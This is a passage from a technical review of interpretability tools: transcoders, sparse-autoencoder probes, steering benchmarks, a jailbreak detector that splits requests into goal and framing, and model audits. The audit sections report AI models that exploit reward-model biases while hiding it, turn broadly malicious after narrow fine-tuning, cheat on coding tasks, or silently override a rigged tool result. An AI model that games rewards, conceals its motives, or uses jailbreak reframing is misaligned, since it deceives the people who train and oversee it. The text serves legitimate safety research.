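A transcoder learns to match a layer's outputs, but many different computations can give the same outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this on a tiny two-step network. The network's first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer combines the answers. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. The transcoder's first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly, so the graph showed a single step instead of two.

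The sparsity penalty encourages a transcoder to combine several steps of a computation into one latent. Suppose A causes B in one layer, and B causes C in the next. A faithful transcoder needs one active latent for each step, but a single latent that detects A and writes both B and C produces the same output. In Ameisen and colleagues' design, the penalty for a latent depends on the length of all its decoder directions joined into one vector. If each direction has length 1, the single latent's joined vector has length 1.41, while two separate latents have a total length of 2. Because the penalty also levels off for large values, the single latent incurs between 50% and 71% of the penalty for two.

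In the refusal example, this could turn a chain into three parallel effects. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and give the Copenhagen prompt as an example. Ordinary transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph hides this.

To test whether the graphs are still informative, they ablated every latent in each graph in the original model, over 20 prompts, and measured the change in later latents. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Ordinary transcoders did about as well, so theirs are not clearly more faithful. A graph therefore seems good enough to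 suggest which latents to test, but a long path needs checking at every step.

A replacement model can match the original's outputs and still miss a step in its computation, as happened with the tiny two-step network. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looks for circuits behind the way AI agents store and retrieve information, and reports that its smallest replacement model chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. It concludes that poor decomposition can't explain why one kind of circuit was absent at that size, but matching outputs alone can't rule that out.

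### Latents that copy neurons

The strongest recent challenge comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 public transcoders and found many latents that nearly duplicate a single neuron. Their encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's. These latents are a minority of the dictionary but can account for over half of all latent activity in late layers.

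They then compared how a transcoder and the MLP layer it replaces respond to small changes in their input. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. In Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The latents that copy neurons reached 0.3 alone, and the others together reached about 0.05. So most of the learned latents helped predict the layer's output without responding to changes as the layer does.

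Latents that don't copy neurons were also less stable. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those copied neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match.

Neurons may be a better basis for circuits than the first section of this report suggests. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that in some settings, circuits made of neurons are as sparse and faithful as those made of learned latents. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were clearly worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found this when they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, but after they added a trained linear correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did.

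Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. Neurons respond to a clear property mainly when they are very active, and their responses are more mixed at lower activations. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. The Jacobian also describes only the effects of small changes, and most of the tests used transcoders that write to one layer. Even so, anyone who builds a graph from transcoders should also build one from neurons, and be wary of a path whose latents don't reappear in a second training run.

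### What the graphs leave out, and how people use them

Freezing attention leaves the computation of attention patterns out of the graph. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting latents.

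Graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress, so explaining why it invents an answer requires explaining why those latents were inactive. Error nodes can leave even more unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. Attackers often write prompts like this, so the method may fail on the inputs that matter most for safety.

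The tools are now widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making these graphs on open models, and researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Training a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B took 17 hours on eight H100 processors (136 processor-hours) with *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open library. Larger models need far more computing time, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 processor-hours for Gemma 2 9B.

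*Believe it or Not*, also presented at ICML in 2026, uses reconstruction error to locate computation added by further training. The paper trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hidden hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without. Cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model should fail wherever the new training added computation, so the paper applied them to the retrained model. The new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. This method can show an investigator where to look, but it requires a trusted earlier version of the model, and a large error doesn't reveal what the new computation does.

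## Monitoring and steering for a known behaviour

People who already know which behaviour to look for can detect it with a probe and change it with an instruction, fine-tuning or a direction computed from example texts, so they don't usually need a circuit. An SAE is worth using for these tasks only if it beats these methods or helps answer a question that they don't.

### SAE probes and ordinary probes

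An SAE probe, like the classifiers in sparse probing, uses a few latents instead of the whole activation. The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they contain no information that an ordinary probe lacks, but the property might be easier to learn from them. With 20 labelled examples and thousands of coordinates, an ordinary probe can fit the examples in many ways that fail on new text. If a latent already represents the property, an SAE probe needs only a threshold on that latent.

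Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage in 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They used the activation at the last token of each text, mainly from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They built the SAE probes as in sparse probing, but with 16 or 128 latents, and compared them with five kinds of classifier that read the activation directly, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

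Picking the best SAE probe by its test score would make SAEs look better than they are. The comparison therefore used, for each task, the test score of whichever probe had the highest validation score, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while the SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. Adding the SAE probe then lowers the test result by 0.02, because its higher validation score gets it selected.

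This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. The last two rows below lacked such data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average gain |
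| Wrong labels | Up to 50% flipped | No average gain |
| Altered test texts | 8 tasks | Often worse |

With ample data, an SAE probe performed best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The result for altered texts matters most for monitoring, because a monitor will be used on text unlike its training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it responded to the English phrase but not the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this. Removing latents whose labels looked irrelevant improved performance slightly on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift in the data had reduced it.

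Latents were more useful for finding mistakes in the datasets. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it differed from the labels in a well-known grammar dataset were ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. Ordinary logistic regression also found many of these errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This is probably because a classifier with only one latent has much less capacity to learn labelling errors than one with thousands of weights.

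In another dataset, a latent active mainly on punctuation distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82. The human texts more often ended in a space and ChatGPT's in a full stop, so a probe could do well without learning anything about writing style. Running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the highest-scoring ones also revealed this flaw. The latent's advantage was that it already had a label and examples.

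In March 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task closer to safety work. SAE probes did worse than linear probes, including on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team therefore gave SAE research a lower priority, though it did not call SAEs useless.

Kantamneni and colleagues also caution that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. Poor performance by SAE probes therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary is bad, but it does remove one reason for building it.

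### How pooling changes the comparison

Some earlier results had favoured SAEs. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes on a single dataset. They gave the SAE probe each latent's highest value across all tokens, instead of its value at the last token, and did the same for the ordinary probe with each coordinate of the activation.

This apparently equal treatment favours latents, because a latent's maximum can be meaningful, while a coordinate's usually isn't. Suppose a probe reads a property along the direction (1, −1). One text has two tokens with activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the first token has a reading of 2. Another text has activations (0, 0) and (2, 2), and both readings are 0. Taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (2, 2) for both texts, so they are identical after pooling.

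Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to look at:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s \cdot q}}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ measures the property and $q$ sets each token's weight. If $v$ and $q$ both equal (1, −1), the first text in the example scores 1.93 and the second scores 0. The next table gives the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won.

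| SAE probes read | Ordinary probes read | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either | Last token or weighted tokens | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain came from giving the SAE probe the whole text while its competitor got only one token. The paper reports using 60 datasets for this comparison, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the exact rates are not very reliable.

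Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, again using a baseline limited to the last token. This weaker baseline probably explains some of the disagreement. However, Lamsiyah and colleagues note that both studies examined pooling, and that they differed in how they selected latents and trained classifiers. For example, Gallifant and colleagues used the whole dictionary and reduced each latent to on or off, although this last step did not significantly help in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. Nobody seems to have varied these choices one at a time, so an ordinary probe with sensible pooling is the safer default for now.

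### Separating what a prompt asks from how it is framed

A probe trained on harmful requests can fail when an attacker keeps the goal but changes the framing so that the request resembles one the model would normally answer. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to detect such requests by splitting an activation into a part for the goal and a part for the framing. Like Sparse Shift Autoencoders, their method learns from pairs of texts, but it requires pairs whose shared factor is known.

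To make the pairs, they started from harmful and harmless prompts and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them, either putting new goals into the same framing or giving the same goal new framings. This gave 6,269 prompts, and over 86,000 pairs for each factor. They then trained a small network, ReDAct, on the activations of a language model whose own weights stayed fixed. Two encoders turn the activation $h$ into a goal vector $v_g$ and a framing vector $v_f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from both. The loss has three terms:

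$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pairs}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb E\big[(v_g \cdot v_f)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb E\|h - \hat h\|^2.$$

*The pair term* makes $v_g$ similar for prompts with the same goal and different for prompts with different goals, and does the same for $v_f$ and framing. For one prompt, with dot product $s_+$ to its partner and $s_j$ to the others, it is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

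where $\tau$ sets how sharply differences count. With $\tau = 1$ and two other prompts, the term is 1.10 if all the dot products are equal. It falls to 0.24 if the partner's is 2 and the others are 0.

The leakage term penalises overlap between the two vectors, and the reconstruction term stops the encoders from discarding information. Farzam and colleagues also use gradient reversal, which trains an encoder to make the unwanted factor harder to predict.

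They avoid pushing leakage to zero. If goal and framing were completely independent, any goal would fit any framing, but many combinations make no sense. Removing all dependence between them could also destroy information that helps detect attacks. The weapons example has the same problem, where forcing correlated factors to be independent produced the wrong code.

However, the leakage term measures separation poorly. If the goal vector is $(t, 0)$ and the framing vector is $(0, t)$, their dot product is always zero, yet both carry exactly the same information. The paper's guarantee doesn't exclude this case. Under ideal conditions, including unlimited data, it ensures that each vector contains all the information about its own factor, but not that it contains nothing about the other.

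A better check is how much of each vector's variance the two factors explain. For Llama 3 8B, the shares are:

| | Goal vector | Framing vector |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by goal | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Explained by framing | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Each vector is tied more closely to the right factor, but the difference is very small for the framing vector. If these shares were DCI importances, the framing vector's disentanglement score would be below 0.01. The separation was clearer in Qwen3 4B, where framing explained 0.29 of the framing vector and goal explained 0.20.

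FrameShield, the detector, uses only the framing vector. It learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts how framing normally varies, and sets aside the directions that account for 80% of that variation. It then measures how far a new prompt departs from the average in the remaining directions, where harmless framings hardly differ. The threshold is meant to flag about 5% of harmless prompts. One version reads the last layer, and the other reads the layer that best separates a set of harmful and harmless examples. The researchers compare both with JBShield, an earlier detector that also works on activations. These are four of the eight models they tested:

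| Accuracy | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The chosen-layer version had the higher accuracy on all eight models, though on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B it had a lower F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), 0.69 against 0.75. The last-layer version did worse than JBShield on Llama 2.

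In a second comparison, on the original attack prompts, the accuracies of FrameShield and JBShield aren't comparable because the two methods were apparently tested with different proportions of attacks. For Mistral 7B, FrameShield has an accuracy of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.64, which is possible only if at most about 16% of the test prompts were attacks. JBShield has 0.88 for both, which requires at least 40%.

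The main results also lack the most informative baseline, an ordinary probe trained on the same prompts. Without it, one can't tell whether splitting the activation helped or whether the 6,269 well-chosen prompts would have been enough on their own. FrameShield would also need a second detector, one for the goal, to catch harmful requests made in plain words, because their framing is ordinary.

### Steering towards a concept

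*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared ways of getting a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. The concepts came from the automatic labels of public SAE latents, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote examples for the methods that need labels, and each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without.

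A language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

and is 0 if any rating is 0. For example, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. With ratings of 2, 2 and 1, this answer scored 1.5. A model steered towards China was asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended Beijing. The concept rating was 2, but the answer ignored the question, so it scored 0.

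Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than the difference between average activations at both steering and detecting the concept in text. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was the only activation-based method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It uses labelled examples to learn a single direction for both detection and steering.

Part of the SAEs' poor result comes from how AxBench matches latents to concepts. It uses labels that describe the texts that activate a latent, not the latent's effect on the output. When Arad and colleagues excluded latents with low output scores, SAE steering became two to three times as effective on the benchmark, which brought it close to the supervised methods.

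Prompting is also a strong baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The quality of the prompt can matter more than steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a sentiment task on Gemma 2 2B where strengthening a group of latents raised the F1 score from 45 to 82 with one prompt, but only from 86 to 89 with a better one.

### Whether the rebuttal compares like with like

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs can do much better if the latents are chosen using labelled data. Their data are posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent–tag pair, they measure how well the latent's activity predicts the tag, with a heavy penalty for being active on posts that lack it. They discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then keep the 50 best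 pairs. For each of these, they clamp the latent at strengths from 100 to 575 and choose the best strength by cross-validation on 20 instructions.

On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting was better than both. The method also worked at a layer the researchers had not used for tuning, but they did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

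The comparison is unequal in several ways, most importantly in how the concepts are chosen. AxBench starts with a list of concepts and scores all of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the concepts for which the dictionary has a well-matched latent. Suppose 50 of 500 concepts have a latent that scores 1.0 and the other 450 score 0.2. The average is 1.0 for the selected concepts but 0.28 for all of them. Someone who needs to steer a particular behaviour can expect a score closer to 0.28, because a missing latent counts as a failure for them.

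The Stack Exchange tags may also be easier concepts than the usual latent labels. Prompting scored higher on the tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler tags better. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags. The claim that SAEs come close to LoRA is therefore based on scores from two different sets of concepts.

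It is less clear how much the individual strengths matter. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe sampling ten instructions for each concept, choosing the best strength on half of them and testing it on the other half, which sounds like a separate choice for each concept. Either way, tuning strengths separately is reasonable if every method gets the same opportunity, and the cross-validation keeps the choice from inflating the score.

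Latents chosen by this method steered better than random latents even when both kept their original automatic labels, so easier concepts can't explain the whole gain. The gain also barely depended on the output score. The rebuttal therefore establishes the narrower claim that good latents for steering exist and that AxBench's way of finding them misses many.

However, this method needs labels, so it gives up the SAE's main advantage of working without them. One could compute a difference of averages directly from the same labelled posts, but the rebuttal doesn't test this. A fair test would fix the concepts before anyone looks at the dictionary, give every method the same labelled posts, and count missing latents as failures. AxBench is also not much like safety work, because adding a topic to an answer is a different task from stopping a model from deceiving someone.

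### Steering the language of a reply

The scores of 84.5 and 42.3 compared at the beginning of this report come from *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026). The task is to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a target language, whatever the language of the question. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for how often the answers are in the target language and one for how relevant they are.

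| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference of average activations | 84.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English, such as "Respond in German" | 67.7 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference of average SAE codes | 42.3 |

Prompting isn't always the most effective method. The model often ignored the instruction and answered in the language of the question, although newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. The linear probes had over 99% detection accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but steering by adding their directions worked badly for many languages.

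The gap between the first and last rows has several possible causes. SAEs were available for only five layers, so the best SAE setting used layer 25, while the best ordinary setting used layer 20. Lamsiyah and colleagues also found that the paper gives conflicting strengths for the SAE method, listing 5 in one place and calling 15 the best in another.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that reconstruction error, or too little training text in some languages, may be to blame. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the edit adds the reconstruction error back, so the model doesn't lose that part of its activation. But the error can still spoil the direction. With bars for averages, $t$ for the target language and $s$ for the source language, the decoded SAE direction is

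$$D(\bar z_t - \bar z_s) = (\bar h_t - \bar h_s) - (\bar e_t - \bar e_s).$$

This is the ordinary difference of averages minus the part of the language difference that ends up in the error. An SAE trained on little Indonesian text would leave much of that difference in the error, and adding the error back later doesn't restore it to the direction. The scores fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. For Chinese, the SAE method scored 85.4, not far below the ordinary method's 97.6. For Indonesian, it scored only 17.9, compared with 94.7 for the ordinary method.

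The formula also averages over the whole dictionary, so this method doesn't test steering with a single latent. Chou and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, switched the output language with up to 90% success by changing one latent in the middle or later layers. The low average is therefore good evidence against this use of an SAE, but weak evidence against steering with a carefully chosen latent.

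### Choosing a probe, a direction or a latent

A linear probe on the activations is a good first choice for detecting a known property with labelled examples. It should use several tokens if the evidence could be anywhere in the text. SAE probes gave no average gain even with a handful of examples, so having few labels is not a reason to switch to latents. If a suitable SAE already exists, it takes little extra work to compare a probe on its latents with the activation probe on validation data. The final test should use text that differs from the training data in language and style, because both kinds of probe can fail on such text.

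An instruction is worth trying first to change a known behaviour. If the model ignores it or users can override it, developers can compute a steering direction from the difference between average activations on contrasting examples. The examples need to match on everything that should stay the same. A probe's direction may not steer the model, but the probe can still help by deciding when to steer. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which constantly strengthening refusal damaged unrelated abilities, and later methods that intervene only on inputs flagged by a detector.

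A latent is a good choice when labels are missing or unreliable, or when someone needs to know what a probe is responding to, such as the punctuation in ChatGPT's texts. It is easier to justify if the same dictionary will be used for many questions, because the dictionary only has to be trained once. A latent used for monitoring should be tested on cases its label should cover, including translations and near misses. A latent used for steering should be tested for its effect on the output and compared with steering by the difference in average activations, computed from whatever labelled examples exist.

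## Auditing a model for problems not known in advance

The main argument for SAEs is that they can help people find problems that nobody has thought to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this also explains why SAEs lose so many comparisons. Those comparisons give a method a concept to detect or steer towards, but in an open-ended investigation the concept is what people are trying to find.

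### The discovery argument

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher can't pick it out beforehand as the answer, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it affects how many people click on a headline.

Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases did, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The same method, applied to human ratings of AI answers, showed that raters often preferred toxic answers, which a developer would want to know before training on the ratings.

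Unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. Once a researcher has used a latent to find a concept, they can label the headlines for that concept directly and ignore the latent. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests would make a poor monitor, but it can still lead a researcher to check protests.

This check protects an auditor from false leads, but it doesn't help when the dictionary has no latent for a problem, because the auditor never forms the hypothesis. The check is also harder in safety work, because nobody can label an answer for a concealed motive just by reading it, as they could label a headline for mentioning a protest. Confirming a hypothesis about such a motive takes experiments on the model.

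### Comparing latents before and after training

One way to find an unexpected change is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a procedure with four steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts, encode their activations with the same SAE, and calculate how much each latent's average value rose.
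2. Rank the latents by this increase.
3. Steer with the highest-ranked latents. Strengthening a relevant latent should produce the behaviour in the original model, and weakening it should suppress the behaviour in the retrained one.
4. Read the texts that most activate the latents that pass, and label them.

The third step matters because many differences arise by chance in a large dictionary. With 2.1 million latents, a statistical test that wrongly flags one latent in a thousand produces about 2,100 false leads.

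They applied this to emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. For example, after GPT-4o was fine-tuned to give wrong advice about car maintenance, it answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

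Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using some of the model's original training text. They measured the latents on 44 prompts meant to reveal misalignment, kept the 1,000 with large increases, and steered with each. For the strongest candidates, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. This left ten latents.

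The latent with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Most of the other latents related to sarcasm or fiction.

Strengthening the "toxic persona" latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" latent was more active.

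Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the bad ones, along with their other habits, because they make that advice more likely. The reasoning of some models supports this explanation without any SAE. After training that rewarded bad answers, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

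*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with a single latent made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and returned misaligned models to almost their original rates of misalignment. The researchers also found that fine-tuning weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so an auditor should also look at the latents that weakened most. When they searched a million web documents for the source of the latents, they found stories about villains and domination.

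### Whether the persona latents could have given a warning

The change in the toxic persona latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Some of these models had been used to select the latent, so the test was not fully independent. The latent's activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the 6,000 training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The score first rose above 0% at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

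The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test as well, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. This result is better evidence for an early-warning system than the perfect separation is, because nobody had chosen the latent to detect that kind of training.

Finding the latents without knowing the behaviour would have been harder. The toxic persona latent, which had the strongest effect, ranked tenth by increase in activity. The three with the next strongest effects ranked 31st, 55th and 89th, and the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. An auditor who examined only the ten latents whose activity increased most would have found the toxic persona latent and missed the other nine.

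Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, and those four latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could feasibly read 100 latents, but would also have to recognise which were dangerous. The study identified these with a steering test that relied on a measure of misalignment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well this step would work without one. They also describe their case as relatively easy, because the behaviour was known, prominent and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief.

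### A model with a hidden objective

A blind audit is a better test because the investigators don't know what is wrong with the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective, using techniques that included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

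The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version built on Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired this objective. Its training text included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases said to be shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

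Success in the earlier audits depended heavily on the training data. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents, which could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. The successful SAE may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an SAE on general text only and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The SAE did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agent had. It revealed latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Agents that could search only the original training text did well, because they tried "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the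 data from later training did worse, because they assumed the fault lay there and mostly searched that data instead.

This is the most direct test of the discovery argument so far, and the SAE did poorly. It found the chocolate quirk, which is the kind of specific, unexpected concept that SAEs should find if the argument is right, but it missed the abstract reason behind the quirks. The experiment covers only one artificial objective. A larger dictionary might have contained the missing latent, but nobody could have known in advance how large it needed to be.

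Agents with a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes an activation in words, found the root cause without any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations behind the answer. Some described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

The NLA had an advantage, however, because it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. It might therefore mention reward models even if the activation contained no information about them. An auditor can use the clue either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence about what the model was computing at that moment. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases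 but not reward models.

### Autoencoders whose code is text

An NLA has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but its code is a passage of up to about 500 tokens. Both parts start as copies of the language model under study. The encoder, called the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation $z$. The decoder, called the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and has to produce the activation:

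$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h).$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, but no gradient passes back through a choice of words. The verbalizer is therefore trained with reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that led to a smaller error more likely.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and in early experiments some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely prevented this by first training both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After this stage the NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. The explanations may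 sound like reports of thoughts partly because the NLAs were first trained on summaries that sounded that way.

To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points, or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes elsewhere in the explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Sometimes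 it wrote odd phrases instead, so the edit did not give it a fully coherent new plan.

The main weakness of NLAs is that they invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements were more often correct when they described the theme of a text rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model believes.

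NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, not counting the first stage. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would require generating about 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens to examine.

### What developers' audits have found

Anthropic has used these tools before releasing models, and some of the findings appear in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before the prompt gave any plausible reason for it. This led the auditors to suspect faulty training examples, a cause nobody had proposed. They confirmed it by searching the training data, where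 they found English translations of prompts paired with answers in the original language.

In another case from the same audit, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. SAE latents supported this explanation. In an attribution graph, a latent for "ends in 91" that was active on the original problem outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

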